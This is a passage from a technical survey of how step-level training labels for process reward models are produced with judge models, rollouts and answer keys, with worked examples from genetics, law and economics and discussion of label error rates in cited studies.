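| 1 | Haemophilia A comes from a recessive variant on the X chromosome. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The woman's father had the disease, so his only X chromosome carried the variant. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Fathers pass that chromosome to all their daughters, so she is a carrier. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
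| 4 | Her partner is unaffected, so his X chromosome has the normal gene. | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 5 | All her sons will inherit the variant from her. | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 6 | Sons have only one X chromosome, so all of them will have the disease. | none | 1 | 1 | none |
| 7 | Daughters get a normal copy from their father, so none of them will have it. | none | 1 | 1 | none |
| 8 | Half of the children will therefore have the disease. | none | 1 | 0 | none |

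The mistake is in step 5, because each son has only a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. A judge that misses it altogether adds three false statements to the training data labelled as correct, in steps 5, 6 and 8. A false alarm at step 3 produces only one wrong label, but it also deletes step 4, which was correct, and step 5, which contained the chain's one real mistake. On a chain with no mistakes, the same false alarm would delete five correct steps.

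A judge that has the reference answer is unlikely to pass this whole chain, because step 8 contradicts that answer. It is more likely to mark the error too late. If it cannot identify the faulty step, it can always mark the last one as wrong. Step 8 then gets the same label an ORM would use, and the seven steps before it are all labeled 1, two of them incorrectly. A judge is more likely to miss an error entirely when a bad argument happens to reach the right option.

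The damage also depends on what happens to the later steps. Uesato and colleagues mark them incorrect instead of discarding them. Under that convention, the false alarm at step 3 would result in six 0s, and the 0s on steps 3 and 4 would be wrong.

### An audit of ninety chains

Zeng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 30 randomly chosen questions. For each question, they took one chain that the judge had passed and two that it had faulted. They agreed with the judge on 25 of the 30 chains it passed (83%) and 42 of the 60 it faulted (70%). Weighting these rates by how common each verdict is in the dataset gives about 76% agreement, which the paper rounds to 75%.

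The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 66% to 93% for the passed chains and 57% to 80% for the faulted ones. The second interval is probably slightly too narrow, because the faulted chains came in pairs from the same question, and an error in interpreting the question may well lead the judge to misjudge both. The design also favours questions of middling difficulty, because only a question with at least one passed chain and two faulted ones could supply all three.

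Thirty questions over fourteen fields come to about two per field, so the audit gives no usable figure for law, biology or economics. If law supplied two questions and the judge was right about all six chains, the confidence interval for the judge's accuracy in law would still extend down to 61%. The machine-learning researchers who built the dataset also did the audit, and both they and the judge could miss a mistake that only a lawyer would notice.

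Agreement on steps can be higher than agreement on chains. If the audit rates hold for the whole dataset, about 6,000 of the passed chains contain an error that the judge missed, and about 14,000 of the faulted ones have a 0 that is misplaced or unwarranted. Even if each of these chains had just one wrong label, 20,000 of the 487,380 step labels would be wrong, or 4%. A developer could then truthfully describe the step labels as 96% accurate even though three in ten of the 0s were wrong, and the 0s are the PRM's only examples of mistakes.

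Zeng and colleagues call their 75% comparable to hand-labelled data such as PRM800K, whose accuracy they put at around 80%. For the 80%, they cite a discussion on PRM800K's GitHub page in a footnote. The most likely match in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, an index of those discussions, is a closed thread with three comments, "Question about the correctness of step-level rating". The paper gives no sample size for the 80% and does not explain whether it refers to steps or whole chains, which matters a great deal given the arithmetic above. Even if the 80% is accurate, the comparison is loose because the interval around the 75% runs from roughly 67% to 84%.

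### The prompt test

Zeng and colleagues then removed both the reference answer and the definitions of GOOD, OK and BAD from the prompt at the same time, and measured agreement again. The table lists agreement for originally passed chains first, then for originally faulted chains.

| | Reference answer shown | Reference answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions included | 83%, 70% | not tested |
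| Definitions removed | not tested | 7%, 62% |

Agreement on the passed chains fell from 83% to 7%, or two chains in 30. The researchers had found 25 of those 30 chains sound, so the simplified judge must have disagreed with them on at least 23 sound chains, presumably by reporting errors that were not there. Its 62% agreement on the faulted chains is weak evidence of skill, because a judge that finds fault with nearly every chain will often be right about the flawed ones.

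The paper concludes that the definitions and the answer are both important, but the test removed both at once, so either change could have caused the whole collapse. Without the definitions, the judge is no longer told that a redundant step is acceptable, and might report every restatement of the question as an error. Without the answer, it may reject a sound argument that it cannot complete itself. The collapse could also have come from losing the instruction to return −1 for a flawless chain, which is in the same block of text as the definitions and may have been removed with them. Testing each removal separately on the same ninety chains would take only 180 more calls to the judge. If agreement on passed chains stayed near 83% with the definitions removed and the answer shown, the missing answer would explain most of the collapse.

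### Grading by hindsight

Seeing a reference answer helps a judge model, but it can reduce the judge's accuracy when a response is written to exploit the reference. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six language models judge pairs of responses to twelve kinds of task. The reference raised the accuracy of all six, by between 0.57 and 4.74 percentage points. The researchers then had another model rewrite the worse response in each pair to exploit the reference. On the rewritten pairs, DeepSeek-V3, which had gained the 4.74 points, was 1.66 points less accurate with the reference than without it. In a further test on olympiad mathematics, judges that had located an error in a solution no longer found it after the solution was reworded in the style of the official one.

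Those judges saw full reference solutions, whereas VersaPRM's judge sees only the right option. This removes the risk that it favors a chain for arguing in a style similar to the reference, but a matching conclusion can mislead it. The earlier chain, for example, found a contract by claiming that every promise to keep an offer open is binding. A judge that knows the answer is yes may check whether the chain arrives there and read the steps charitably, in which case it would label a false statement of law as correct (1).

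Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency directly in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, deleted a premise from the question that the solution relied on, or made the argument circular. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade. The researchers counted any grade below 3 as noticing the flaw.

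All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 83.4%. Newer models do much better, but even the best passed about one in six of these flawed solutions. Most models did well on circular arguments, but all of them did poorly on missing steps.

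The graders' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem first and then looked for their own answer in the solution. Some missed the flaw, and others noticed something odd but invented a justification for it. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution in which a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" supposedly fixed the number of toy trucks at 20, and it credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. In four open models, the researchers also replaced the internal representation of the valid final answer with that of an invalid one. This flipped verdicts at substantial rates, which is good evidence that the answer itself was one of the causes of the verdicts.

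These graders could work out the answers themselves, so none needed to be shown a reference answer. Showing one probably extends the same bias to questions a judge could not solve alone, such as hard questions of law. However, the failure rates do not apply to step labels, because every sentence in a shuffled solution may still be true, and a labeller judging sentences one at a time could fairly give each a 1. The problems were also all mathematical, and judges may well do worse on multiple-choice questions in law, where bad reasoning reaches the right answer more easily.

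Seeing the reference answer also affects how the judge labels chains with wrong answers. The instructions require at least one 0 in every such chain, so the judge may give the 0 to an early step that a reader without the answer would have accepted. If the reference answer is wrong, a sound chain gets a 0 too. A developer can easily check for hindsight bias by counting the chains that reached the right option but still received a 0. If there are hardly any, the judge has mostly copied the outcome label, and its step labels add little beyond a guess about where each failed chain went wrong.

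### A newer judge that is too strict

Judges can also be too strict. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its grades with the human labels, treating neutral steps as unsound. GPT-5-mini called 83.1% of the steps sound, while the human labellers had accepted 91.3%. It was strictest on steps that calculated or verified something, and it grew stricter towards the end of a chain. On a test sample, it matched the human labels 79.0% of the time, whereas calling every step sound would have matched them 91.6% of the time but caught no errors.

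Strictness of this kind is costly under the first-error rule. The gap between 91.3% and 83.1% means that GPT-5-mini rejected at least 9% of the sound steps. If those rejections fell independently, the chance that a sound eight-step chain would survive intact would be

$$(1 - 0.09)^8 \approx 0.47$$

so the judge would report a false error in about half of all such chains. Real rejections probably cluster in certain chains, which would lower the figure. But the calculation explains how a judge with a modest error rate on steps can do badly on whole chains, and why longer chains suffer most.

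The researchers then told GPT-5-mini in plain words how strict it had been and asked it to grade again. Agreement rose to 85.7%, false alarms fell by half, and the extra pass over the test sample cost about 30 cents. A message about the overall gap worked as well as one that listed the kinds of step it had treated too harshly. The feedback made GPT-5-mini more lenient but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, so it would not help a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge. Measuring the gap also requires about 1,000 expert labels. At the five to ten minutes per step that REVEAL's annotators needed, those labels would take a lawyer or biologist between 80 and 170 hours.

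### Labelling past the first error

Under Zeng and colleagues' definitions, a GOOD step can correct an earlier mistake, but no label in their dataset records such a correction because the first-error rule discards the step. This mattered less when language models rarely went back over their work, but recent reasoning models often do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that even in ProcessBench, an earlier mathematics benchmark with human step labels, 15.3% of the chains contain a wrong step but still end in the right answer.

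PRMs trained the usual way are poor at recognising when a solution recovers from a mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three on mathematics solutions that all ended correctly. The best accepted 98% of the error-free solutions but 88% of those with a corrected mistake. For the PRM from the Math-Shepherd project, acceptance fell from 79% to 27%.

Yang and colleagues therefore had a judge model label every step, and added two rules for steps that follow a mistake. A step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts afresh on a sound approach. Under these rules, step 6 of the haemophilia chain gets a 0 because it builds on the claim that all sons inherit the variant, and step 8 also gets a 0. The rules don't cover step 7, which makes a true statement about daughters that neither builds on the mistake nor corrects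 it. Steps like this are common in law and medicine, where an answer often deals with several separate issues in turn, so guidelines for those fields would need a third rule.

To find out whether the extra labels helped, the researchers trained one PRM on every label and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. When choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, the first reached 79.2% and the second 78.0%. A third PRM, trained on enough additional truncated solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels, also reached 79.2%, so on these problems the benefit came from getting more labels out of each solution. The PRM trained on every label did slightly better on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, but the difference was only one or two questions out of 30.

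Labelling every step is also harder for the judge, which has to work out what each later step depends on. Human checkers in the same study accepted 66.8% of GPT-4o's step judgements, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96.3% of o1's, and they accepted a judgement only if its stated reason was also reasonable. The checkers read the judge's reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them. More importantly, the study covers only mathematics, where a correction is fairly easy to recognise. A change of course halfway through a legal argument may correct an error or move from one defensible reading to another, and the judge model would need to know the law to tell which.

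### What VersaPRM gained from its labels

Zeng and colleagues took a Llama-3.1-8B model they had already trained on PRM800K and trained it further on the new labels. They tested the resulting model with weighted majority voting over 16 chains per question from the smaller Llama model, scoring each chain by its lowest-scoring step. The percentages below are shares of questions answered correctly.

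| Field | Test questions | Plain majority vote | PRM before the new labels | VersaPRM | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 145 | 35.93 | 36.90 | 43.86 | 7.93 |
| Biology | 127 | 75.38 | 76.38 | 80.00 | 4.62 |
| Economics | 149 | 62.00 | 62.40 | 64.27 | 2.27 |
| Health | 140 | 63.36 | 64.50 | 65.50 | 2.14 |
| Mathematics | 150 | 62.40 | 65.40 | 68.87 | 6.47 |

The 7.9-point gain in law is the largest in any field and amounts to eleven or twelve questions. The gain in economics is three or four questions, which could easily be chance. In the abstracts of both the preprint and the published version, Zeng and colleagues contrast the law result with a gain of 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In the paper's results, however, Math-Shepherd gained 1.3 points and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained 0.35. Against the same PRM before training on the new labels, which is the fairest comparison,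 the gain in law is 7.0 points.

Familiarity with the format of MMLU-Pro could explain part of the improvement. To address this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics portion of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all fields. The second PRM did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, which suggests that the variety of subjects mattered. VersaPRM also slightly improved results on law questions when the chains came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the one that wrote VersaPRM's training data.

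Adding artificial mistakes to the training data helped little. The researchers gave the 70B model chains it had passed and asked it to rewrite one step to include a subtle error. Each request offered two types of error, drawn at random from a list of five: contradicting an earlier step, irrelevance, factual error, false assumption and misreading the question. This produced 73,829 wrong steps in known positions, more than the 47,163 the judge had found. Training on them as well brought no significant improvement overall, though the appendix reports some benefit with weighted voting in the fields furthest from mathematics. The planted mistakes may be too unlike the ones models make unprompted. Some may also be in chains that were already flawed, since the audit disagreed with one in six of the judge's passes.

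These gains do not prove that the labels are accurate, because a PRM can improve even when many of its labels are wrong. The gains may not even depend on the step labels. The judge saw the reference answer, so its labels carry information about which chains ended correctly. Lee and colleagues reused VersaPRM's training data to compare PRMs with ORMs built on the same underlying model. Across the fourteen fields, an ORM did about as well as a PRM trained on the judge's step labels. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the PRM was better.

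Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to errors in the machine-written labels. They tried using Gemini 2.0 Flash to refine the labels for a type of PRM that writes out its check of each step before scoring the chain, but this did not improve the PRM's choice of answers. This is only weak evidence about the effect of accurate labels, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is another judge model and may have made many of the same mistakes.

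## Labels inferred from reaching the right answer

Rollout labels depend on whether a model continuing from a step gets the final answer right, so a false step can be labeled as good if it still leads to the right answer. The method is appealing in fields such as law or biology because it doesn't require a judge who knows the subject, only an answer key written with expertise.

### The rollout procedure

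To label step $t$ of a chain, the developer:

1. gives a language model, the completer, the question and steps 1 to $t$;
2. samples $K$ continuations, each ending in a final answer;
3. counts the number $k$ that match the reference answer;
4. keeps the fraction $k/K$ as a soft label, or converts it into a hard label, which is 1 if $k$ reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise.

Common choices are 8 or 16 continuations and a threshold of one success. The table applies the procedure to the haemophilia chain, whose reference answer is a quarter. The success counts are invented and use $K = 8$.

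| Step | Careful reader | Successes | Soft label | Hard label, one success | Hard label, four successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The variant is recessive and on the X chromosome | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Her father's X carried it | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. She is a carrier | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Her partner's X is normal | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. All her sons will inherit the variant | 0 | 3 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
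| 6. All her sons will have the disease | none | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | none |
| 7. No daughter will have it | none | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | none |
| 8. Half of the children will have it | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The completer corrected the mistake in three continuations from step 5. The one-success rule therefore gives the false step a label of 1 and assigns the 0 to step 8, three steps late.

Labelling this chain takes 64 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method from a project called OmegaPRM that needs fewer because it finds the first error by binary search. The developer tests a step in the middle, looks later in the chain if any continuation succeeds and earlier if none does, and repeats. Eight steps need three tests, or 24 continuations. The search relies on successes stopping at the first error,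 so here it would also end at step 8.

The fraction $k/K$ estimates

$$r_t = \Pr(\text{the completer reaches the reference answer} \mid \text{question}, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

which depends on the completer and the answer key as well as on the step. With a different completer $r_t$ changes, but whether all the woman's sons inherit the variant does not. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts future success a value model, and argue that training on rollout labels turns a PRM partly into one. Correctness and the chance of success also behave differently along a chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels everything written so far as a unit, so once an error occurs every later label is wrong too. The chance of success can recover as soon as the model corrects itself. For deciding which unfinished chain to continue, $r_t$ is exactly what a developer wants. It becomes a label error only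 when someone reads it as a verdict on the step.

Eight continuations also give a poor estimate of $r_t$. If the true rate is 50%, there is a 29% chance that two or fewer, or six or more, will succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count of successes out of $K$ instead of as the success rate, and *SCAN* (2025) tries to remove such noise before and during training.

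### How often a worthless step passes

Suppose a step contributes nothing, and the completer then guesses independently each time among the possible answers. With a chance $g$ of guessing right, the step reaches a threshold of $m$ successes with probability

$$P(k \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} g^j (1-g)^{K-j}$$

which is $1 - (1-g)^K$ when one success is enough. For $K = 8$:

| Possible answers | Example | Passes with one success | Passes with four successes |
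|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Is there a contract? | 99.6% | 64% |
| 3 | Does the drug raise, lower or not change the gene's activity? | 96% | 26% |
| 4 | A typical multiple-choice exam | 90% | 11% |
| 10 | MMLU-Pro | 57% | 0.5% |

The one-success rule therefore gives a 1 to almost every worthless step on a yes/no legal question. In mathematics the answer is usually a number or an expression, so $g$ is close to zero. Sampling more continuations makes the one-success rule pass more worthless steps, because each continuation is another chance to guess right. With 16 continuations, the pass rate for ten options rises from 57% to 81%. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a project to train a medical reasoning model, had a related problem in which complex multiple-choice questions often had simple, guessable answers, so flawed reasoning earned the reward for a correct answer.

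Requiring at least four successes in eight completions removes most lucky passes when a question has ten options, but it also rejects many sound steps in difficult questions. If the completer reaches the right answer only 30% of the time after a sound step, that step meets the threshold 19% of the time. With a threshold of one success, it would pass 94% of the time. No single threshold suits both questions that are easy to guess and questions that are hard to solve, and a difficult yes/no question in law has both properties.

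The calculation also assumes that a guessing completer is equally likely to pick any answer. Suppose 70% of the appeals in a dataset were dismissed, and a completer that is guessing answers "dismissed" 70% of the time. A worthless step then reaches four successes in 94% of cases where the court dismissed the appeal and in 19% of cases where it didn't. The labels would largely reflect which side won, and a PRM could learn to favour whatever wording usually comes before a dismissal.

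Real guesses also aren't independent, because one model produces all eight from the same text. In the extreme case, the model picks the same option every time, so a worthless step passes half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time on a four-option question, whatever the threshold. Real completers probably fall between this extreme and the independent guessing assumed in the table.

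Rollouts are better at catching steps that actively mislead. If a false statement of law makes the completer reach the right answer only 5% of the time, the step passes the one-success rule 34% of the time, compared with 99.6% for an empty step on the same yes/no question. A developer could look for this effect by comparing the success rate before and after each step. But with eight continuations on each side and true rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, so only a very misleading step would stand out.

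### Repairs, later failures and false mechanisms

A capable completer often repairs a wrong step and reaches the right answer, as in the haemophilia chain, so the wrong step is labelled correct. Stronger models are better at repairing errors, so upgrading the completer can make the labels of wrong steps less accurate.

A weak completer has the opposite effect. In the economics question about a legal minimum wage of \$12 in a town with one large employer, one chain begins with a sound step: "This firm must raise everyone's pay to attract more staff, so the competitive model doesn't apply." If the completer has learned only the standard textbook result, it may write in all eight continuations that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The reference answer is that employment rises, so the sound step gets a 0 and the developer discards the rest of the chain. Such systematic errors would occur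 mostly in the less familiar parts of a field, where a completer is most likely to make mistakes.

Changing the completer or the threshold doesn't help when a false mechanism points to the right answer. Suppose the drug in the liver-cancer example lowers gene G by a route that doesn't involve protein T. The step that explains the effect through T is false, but all eight continuations will probably repeat its correct prediction, giving it a perfect score. In the bicycle case, the false claim that every promise to keep an offer open is binding scores equally well. Neither error causes a problem later, so nothing prompts a correction.

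### Noise-aware learning

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often rollout labels agree with human labels on part of PRM800K's test set. They used the one-success rule with seven completers from Alibaba's Qwen family. The labels matched on 61% to 67% of steps. Agreement didn't increase with size. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, matched on 63% of steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter completer specialised in mathematics matched on 66%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5-mini's 79% on PRM800K, because the two samples may contain different shares of wrong steps.

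The researchers attribute the disagreements to the first two failures above, which are errors that are later repaired and sound steps followed by mistakes. They give an example of each from a PRM trained on rollout labels. In one chain, the model treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and the PRM scores that step at 0.89. In another, the PRM scores a correct conversion from base 3 at only 0.40.

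Their remedy has two stages. In the first, a judge model reads each successful continuation and counts it as a failure for the step being labelled if it explicitly revises or rejects that step. In the haemophilia chain, all three successes after step 5 depended on rejecting it, so its success count and label would both fall to 0. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%.

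The second stage deals mainly with sound steps that were labeled 0. The researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to rescore every step. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score, so a label of 1 becomes 0.43 if the PRM scores the step at 0.43. They then train a new PRM on the updated labels. They do this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

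| Training labels | Locating errors on ProcessBench (average F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts alone | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing repaired steps | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The F1 score here combines how often a PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it accepts one with no errors. The gains in locating errors are large, but the final best-of-8 result barely exceeds a plain majority vote, which reached 75.8%.

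Relabelling relies on the PRM being right more often than the label when the two strongly disagree. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage, but they also found that the corrected labels still differed from the human ones on about three steps in ten. Relabelling can average out scattered errors. But if the rollouts consistently credit a popular misreading of a statute, the PRM will learn the misreading, and relabelling won't correct those labels.

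The first stage also misses some errors because it catches only explicit corrections. If a continuation ignores the false rule in step 3 of the bicycle chain and applies the right one without comment, it still counts as evidence that the step is correct. The stage also misses false mechanisms, since they go uncorrected. All these tests used mathematics problems, where a judge can spot a correction fairly easily.

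### Positive labels with very few successes

Under the one-success rule, a step gets a label of 1 whether one of its 16 continuations succeeds or all 16 do. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how these weak positives affect training. Its dataset contains about 565,000 chains of reasoning about images, with 3.17 million steps and 16 continuations per step. Only 3.6% of the steps are labeled 0.

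They argue that a positive label with very few successes often behaves like a flipped label, a 0 that luck or a later repair turned into a 1. In their model, a positive step is less likely to be unreliable the more successes it has. If every success rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, one success in 16 attempts would leave a 95% probability that the true rate is below a quarter, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

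Raising the threshold made the PRMs worse. The table gives their overall F1 scores on a benchmark with human step labels, for two underlying models.

| Labels | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one continuation succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| 1 if at least two succeed | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| 1 if at least three succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Fraction of successes | 61.5 | 62.2 |

Li and colleagues think that steps with few successes are a mixture of lucky wrong ones and sound ones in hard problems. A higher threshold correctly turns some of the first group into 0s, but also marks the second group as wrong. They therefore leave the labels alone and choose which chains to train on. With $p$ the share of a chain's steps labelled 1 and $R$ the average success rate of those steps, a chain scores

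$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big) \times R$$

This score favours chains that contain both kinds of label and whose positive steps usually succeed. A chain scores 0.18 if three-quarters of its steps are labelled 1 and those steps average 12 successes in 16. If those steps averaged 2 successes, it would score 0.03. Training InternVL2.5-8B on the top-scoring tenth of the data gave 65.5, slightly above the 65.1 from the full dataset.

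The direct evidence against weak positives is more modest. The quarter of the data with the lowest success rates still beat a random quarter, 64.2 to 63.4, probably because it contained more than three times as many 0s. A subset of the same size with a similar share of 0s but higher success rates reached 64.7. The benchmark is largely visual mathematics, and the balance between lucky and hard-won successes could be very different on a multiple-choice law exam, where many more correct answers come from luck.

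### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues compared a judge with rollouts on the same 860,000 mathematics chains. The comparison also included PRMs trained on two existing datasets, Math-Shepherd (rollout labels) and PRM800K (human labels).

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Grade-school problems, F1 | Olympiad problems, F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
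|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection from the fewest examples, but that comparison is not fully controlled because PRM800K contains different problems and solutions. The judge's labels and the larger rollout dataset cover the same chains, so the gap between them does come from the labels. The PRM trained on rollouts did better on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad ones, where it accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This is consistent with rollouts marking sound steps as wrong when the completer cannot finish the solution from them.

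Best-of-8 selection ranked the last three sources in the opposite order, though all four PRMs did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Because best-of-8 is scored by final answer, it doesn't reward a PRM for detecting bad reasoning and can even penalise it. On ProcessBench solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error 3.8% of the time and the one trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems.

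The researchers also found that the usual ways of scoring a chain work poorly for rollout-trained PRMs. If the chance of success is 60% after each of three steps, the chain's chance is still 60%, but multiplying the scores gives 22%. Using the last step's score worked much better for these PRMs, while the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judge or human labels.

Some of the reasons rollouts perform poorly apply in any field. Rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, while ProcessBench tests judgements of whether the step is correct. The completer's limits also affect the labels, probably more in specialised subjects. Wrong reasoning also sometimes leads to right answers, and the researchers found this more often on harder problems.

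The judge's advantage is less certain to carry over outside mathematics, because the judge Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could check a calculation by repeating it. A judge that doesn't know the relevant law or biology may do no better than rollouts, which is one reason to use the two as separate signals. The advice on thresholds probably doesn't carry over. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold from one to seven successes in eight rollouts and, like Li and colleagues, got the best results with one. That makes sense when answers are hard to guess, but on yes/no questions the same rule would label hardly any steps 0.

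### When the answer key is wrong

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that rollout labels still depend on the final answer. If the reference answer is wrong, every step in every chain on that question is labeled against the wrong standard. Suppose the key to the bicycle question wrongly says that there is no contract. A good completer starting from the two sound opening steps recalls the Code's exception and finds a contract all eight times, so the first step gets a 0. The misstatement of law in step 3, followed by "no contract", can match the key all eight times. A better completer makes the labels worse because it reaches the key's wrong answer less often. A judge model given the same key may at least accept a true opening step and give the 0 to the conclusion.

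In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of four-option exam questions. They estimate that 6.5% of all the questions are flawed, but the rate varies greatly by subject.

| Subject (100 questions each) | Flawed | Wrong key | Several right answers | No right answer | Unclear question or options |
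|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| High school biology | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| College biology | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Econometrics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| High school macroeconomics | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong keys in virology seem to come mostly from mistakes in extracting questions from a textbook. The problem in law is harder to fix because, although only two keys were wrong, eleven questions had more than one defensible answer, and many depended on American law without any indication of it. A chain with sound reasoning for a defensible answer that isn't in the key gets 0s, and sampling more continuations won't change that. The samples are small, so the true share of flawed law questions could be about 12% to 27%. MMLU-Pro drew many of its questions from MMLU but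 filtered them and added options, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

Gema and colleagues also found that, in professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, and sometimes better. They suggest that the models had memorised the incorrect answer keys. A completer that remembers the key will reach it regardless of the steps it is given, so every step gets a label of 1, whether or not it is correct.

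Answer keys that language models helped to write can be much worse. MedCalc-Bench asks for clinical risk scores computed from patient notes. For its answer key, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and scripts calculated the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals, and accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed or nearly agreed. At least 27% of the original answers appeared to be wrong or impossible to compute. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin. In another, the script for a coma scale counted one component twice. A third answer included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

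Three physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves. They agreed with the original key in 20% of cases and with the recomputed one in 74%, so about a quarter of the recomputed answers were still wrong. Only one physician reviewed each case, and the researchers had picked the cases where the two keys differed most, so neither percentage describes the whole benchmark.

Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the physicians' 50 cases, accuracy rose from 28% to 38.4% for the first and 51.9% for the second. The gap was 8.7 points on 887 test questions, though these were graded against the recomputed answers. The rewards depended only on final answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on a PRM. But rollout labeling also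 checks final answers against the key, once for every continuation of every step.

Developers can use rollouts to look for wrong answer keys before labelling any steps. If all eight continuations from the question alone agree on an answer that differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the completer is consistently wrong, and an expert needs to read only those questions. This works less well where several answers are defensible. When Gema and colleagues tested four language models on identifying flawed questions, the best F1 score was 81 in virology but only 32 in professional law. Virology has many flawed questions, which makes a high score easier to get, and the models date from 2024. But law is also the subject where a completer's answers are most likely to rest on the same unstated assumptions as the key.

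## Labels that combine several signals

Rollouts and judge models tend to fail on different steps. In the bicycle case, a judge that knows contract law would reject the false rule that rollouts reward. In the minimum-wage question, a judge that understands monopsony would accept the sound step that rollouts from a weak completer reject. Builders of specialist datasets combine signals in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that keeping only the labels that different sources agree on can make machine-written labels more reliable.

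A judge model working alone in a specialist field can also be very weak. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Qwen3-14B scored 0.67 when it saw the reference answer and 0.09 when it didn't. This is a good reason to show a judge the answer, or something richer such as a court's reasons or a medical textbook, as the three systems below all do.

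### Hong Kong judgments and the lowest of three scores

LegalReasoner predicts whether a court will support or reject a plaintiff's claim. Its researchers collected 185,495 Hong Kong cases dating from 1900 to 2023. GPT-4 extracted the claim, the facts, the disputed issues, the court's reasoning and the ruling, and the researchers kept the 58,130 cases that had all the essential parts. Each step in a chain about one of these cases gets three scores:

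- Correctness: GPT-4 compares the step with the facts, the court's reasoning and the ruling, and judges whether it fits the evidence and follows proper legal logic.
- Progress: GPT-4 makes the same comparison and judges whether the step moves the argument towards the final judgment.
- Potential: the share of rollouts from the step that reach the court's ruling.

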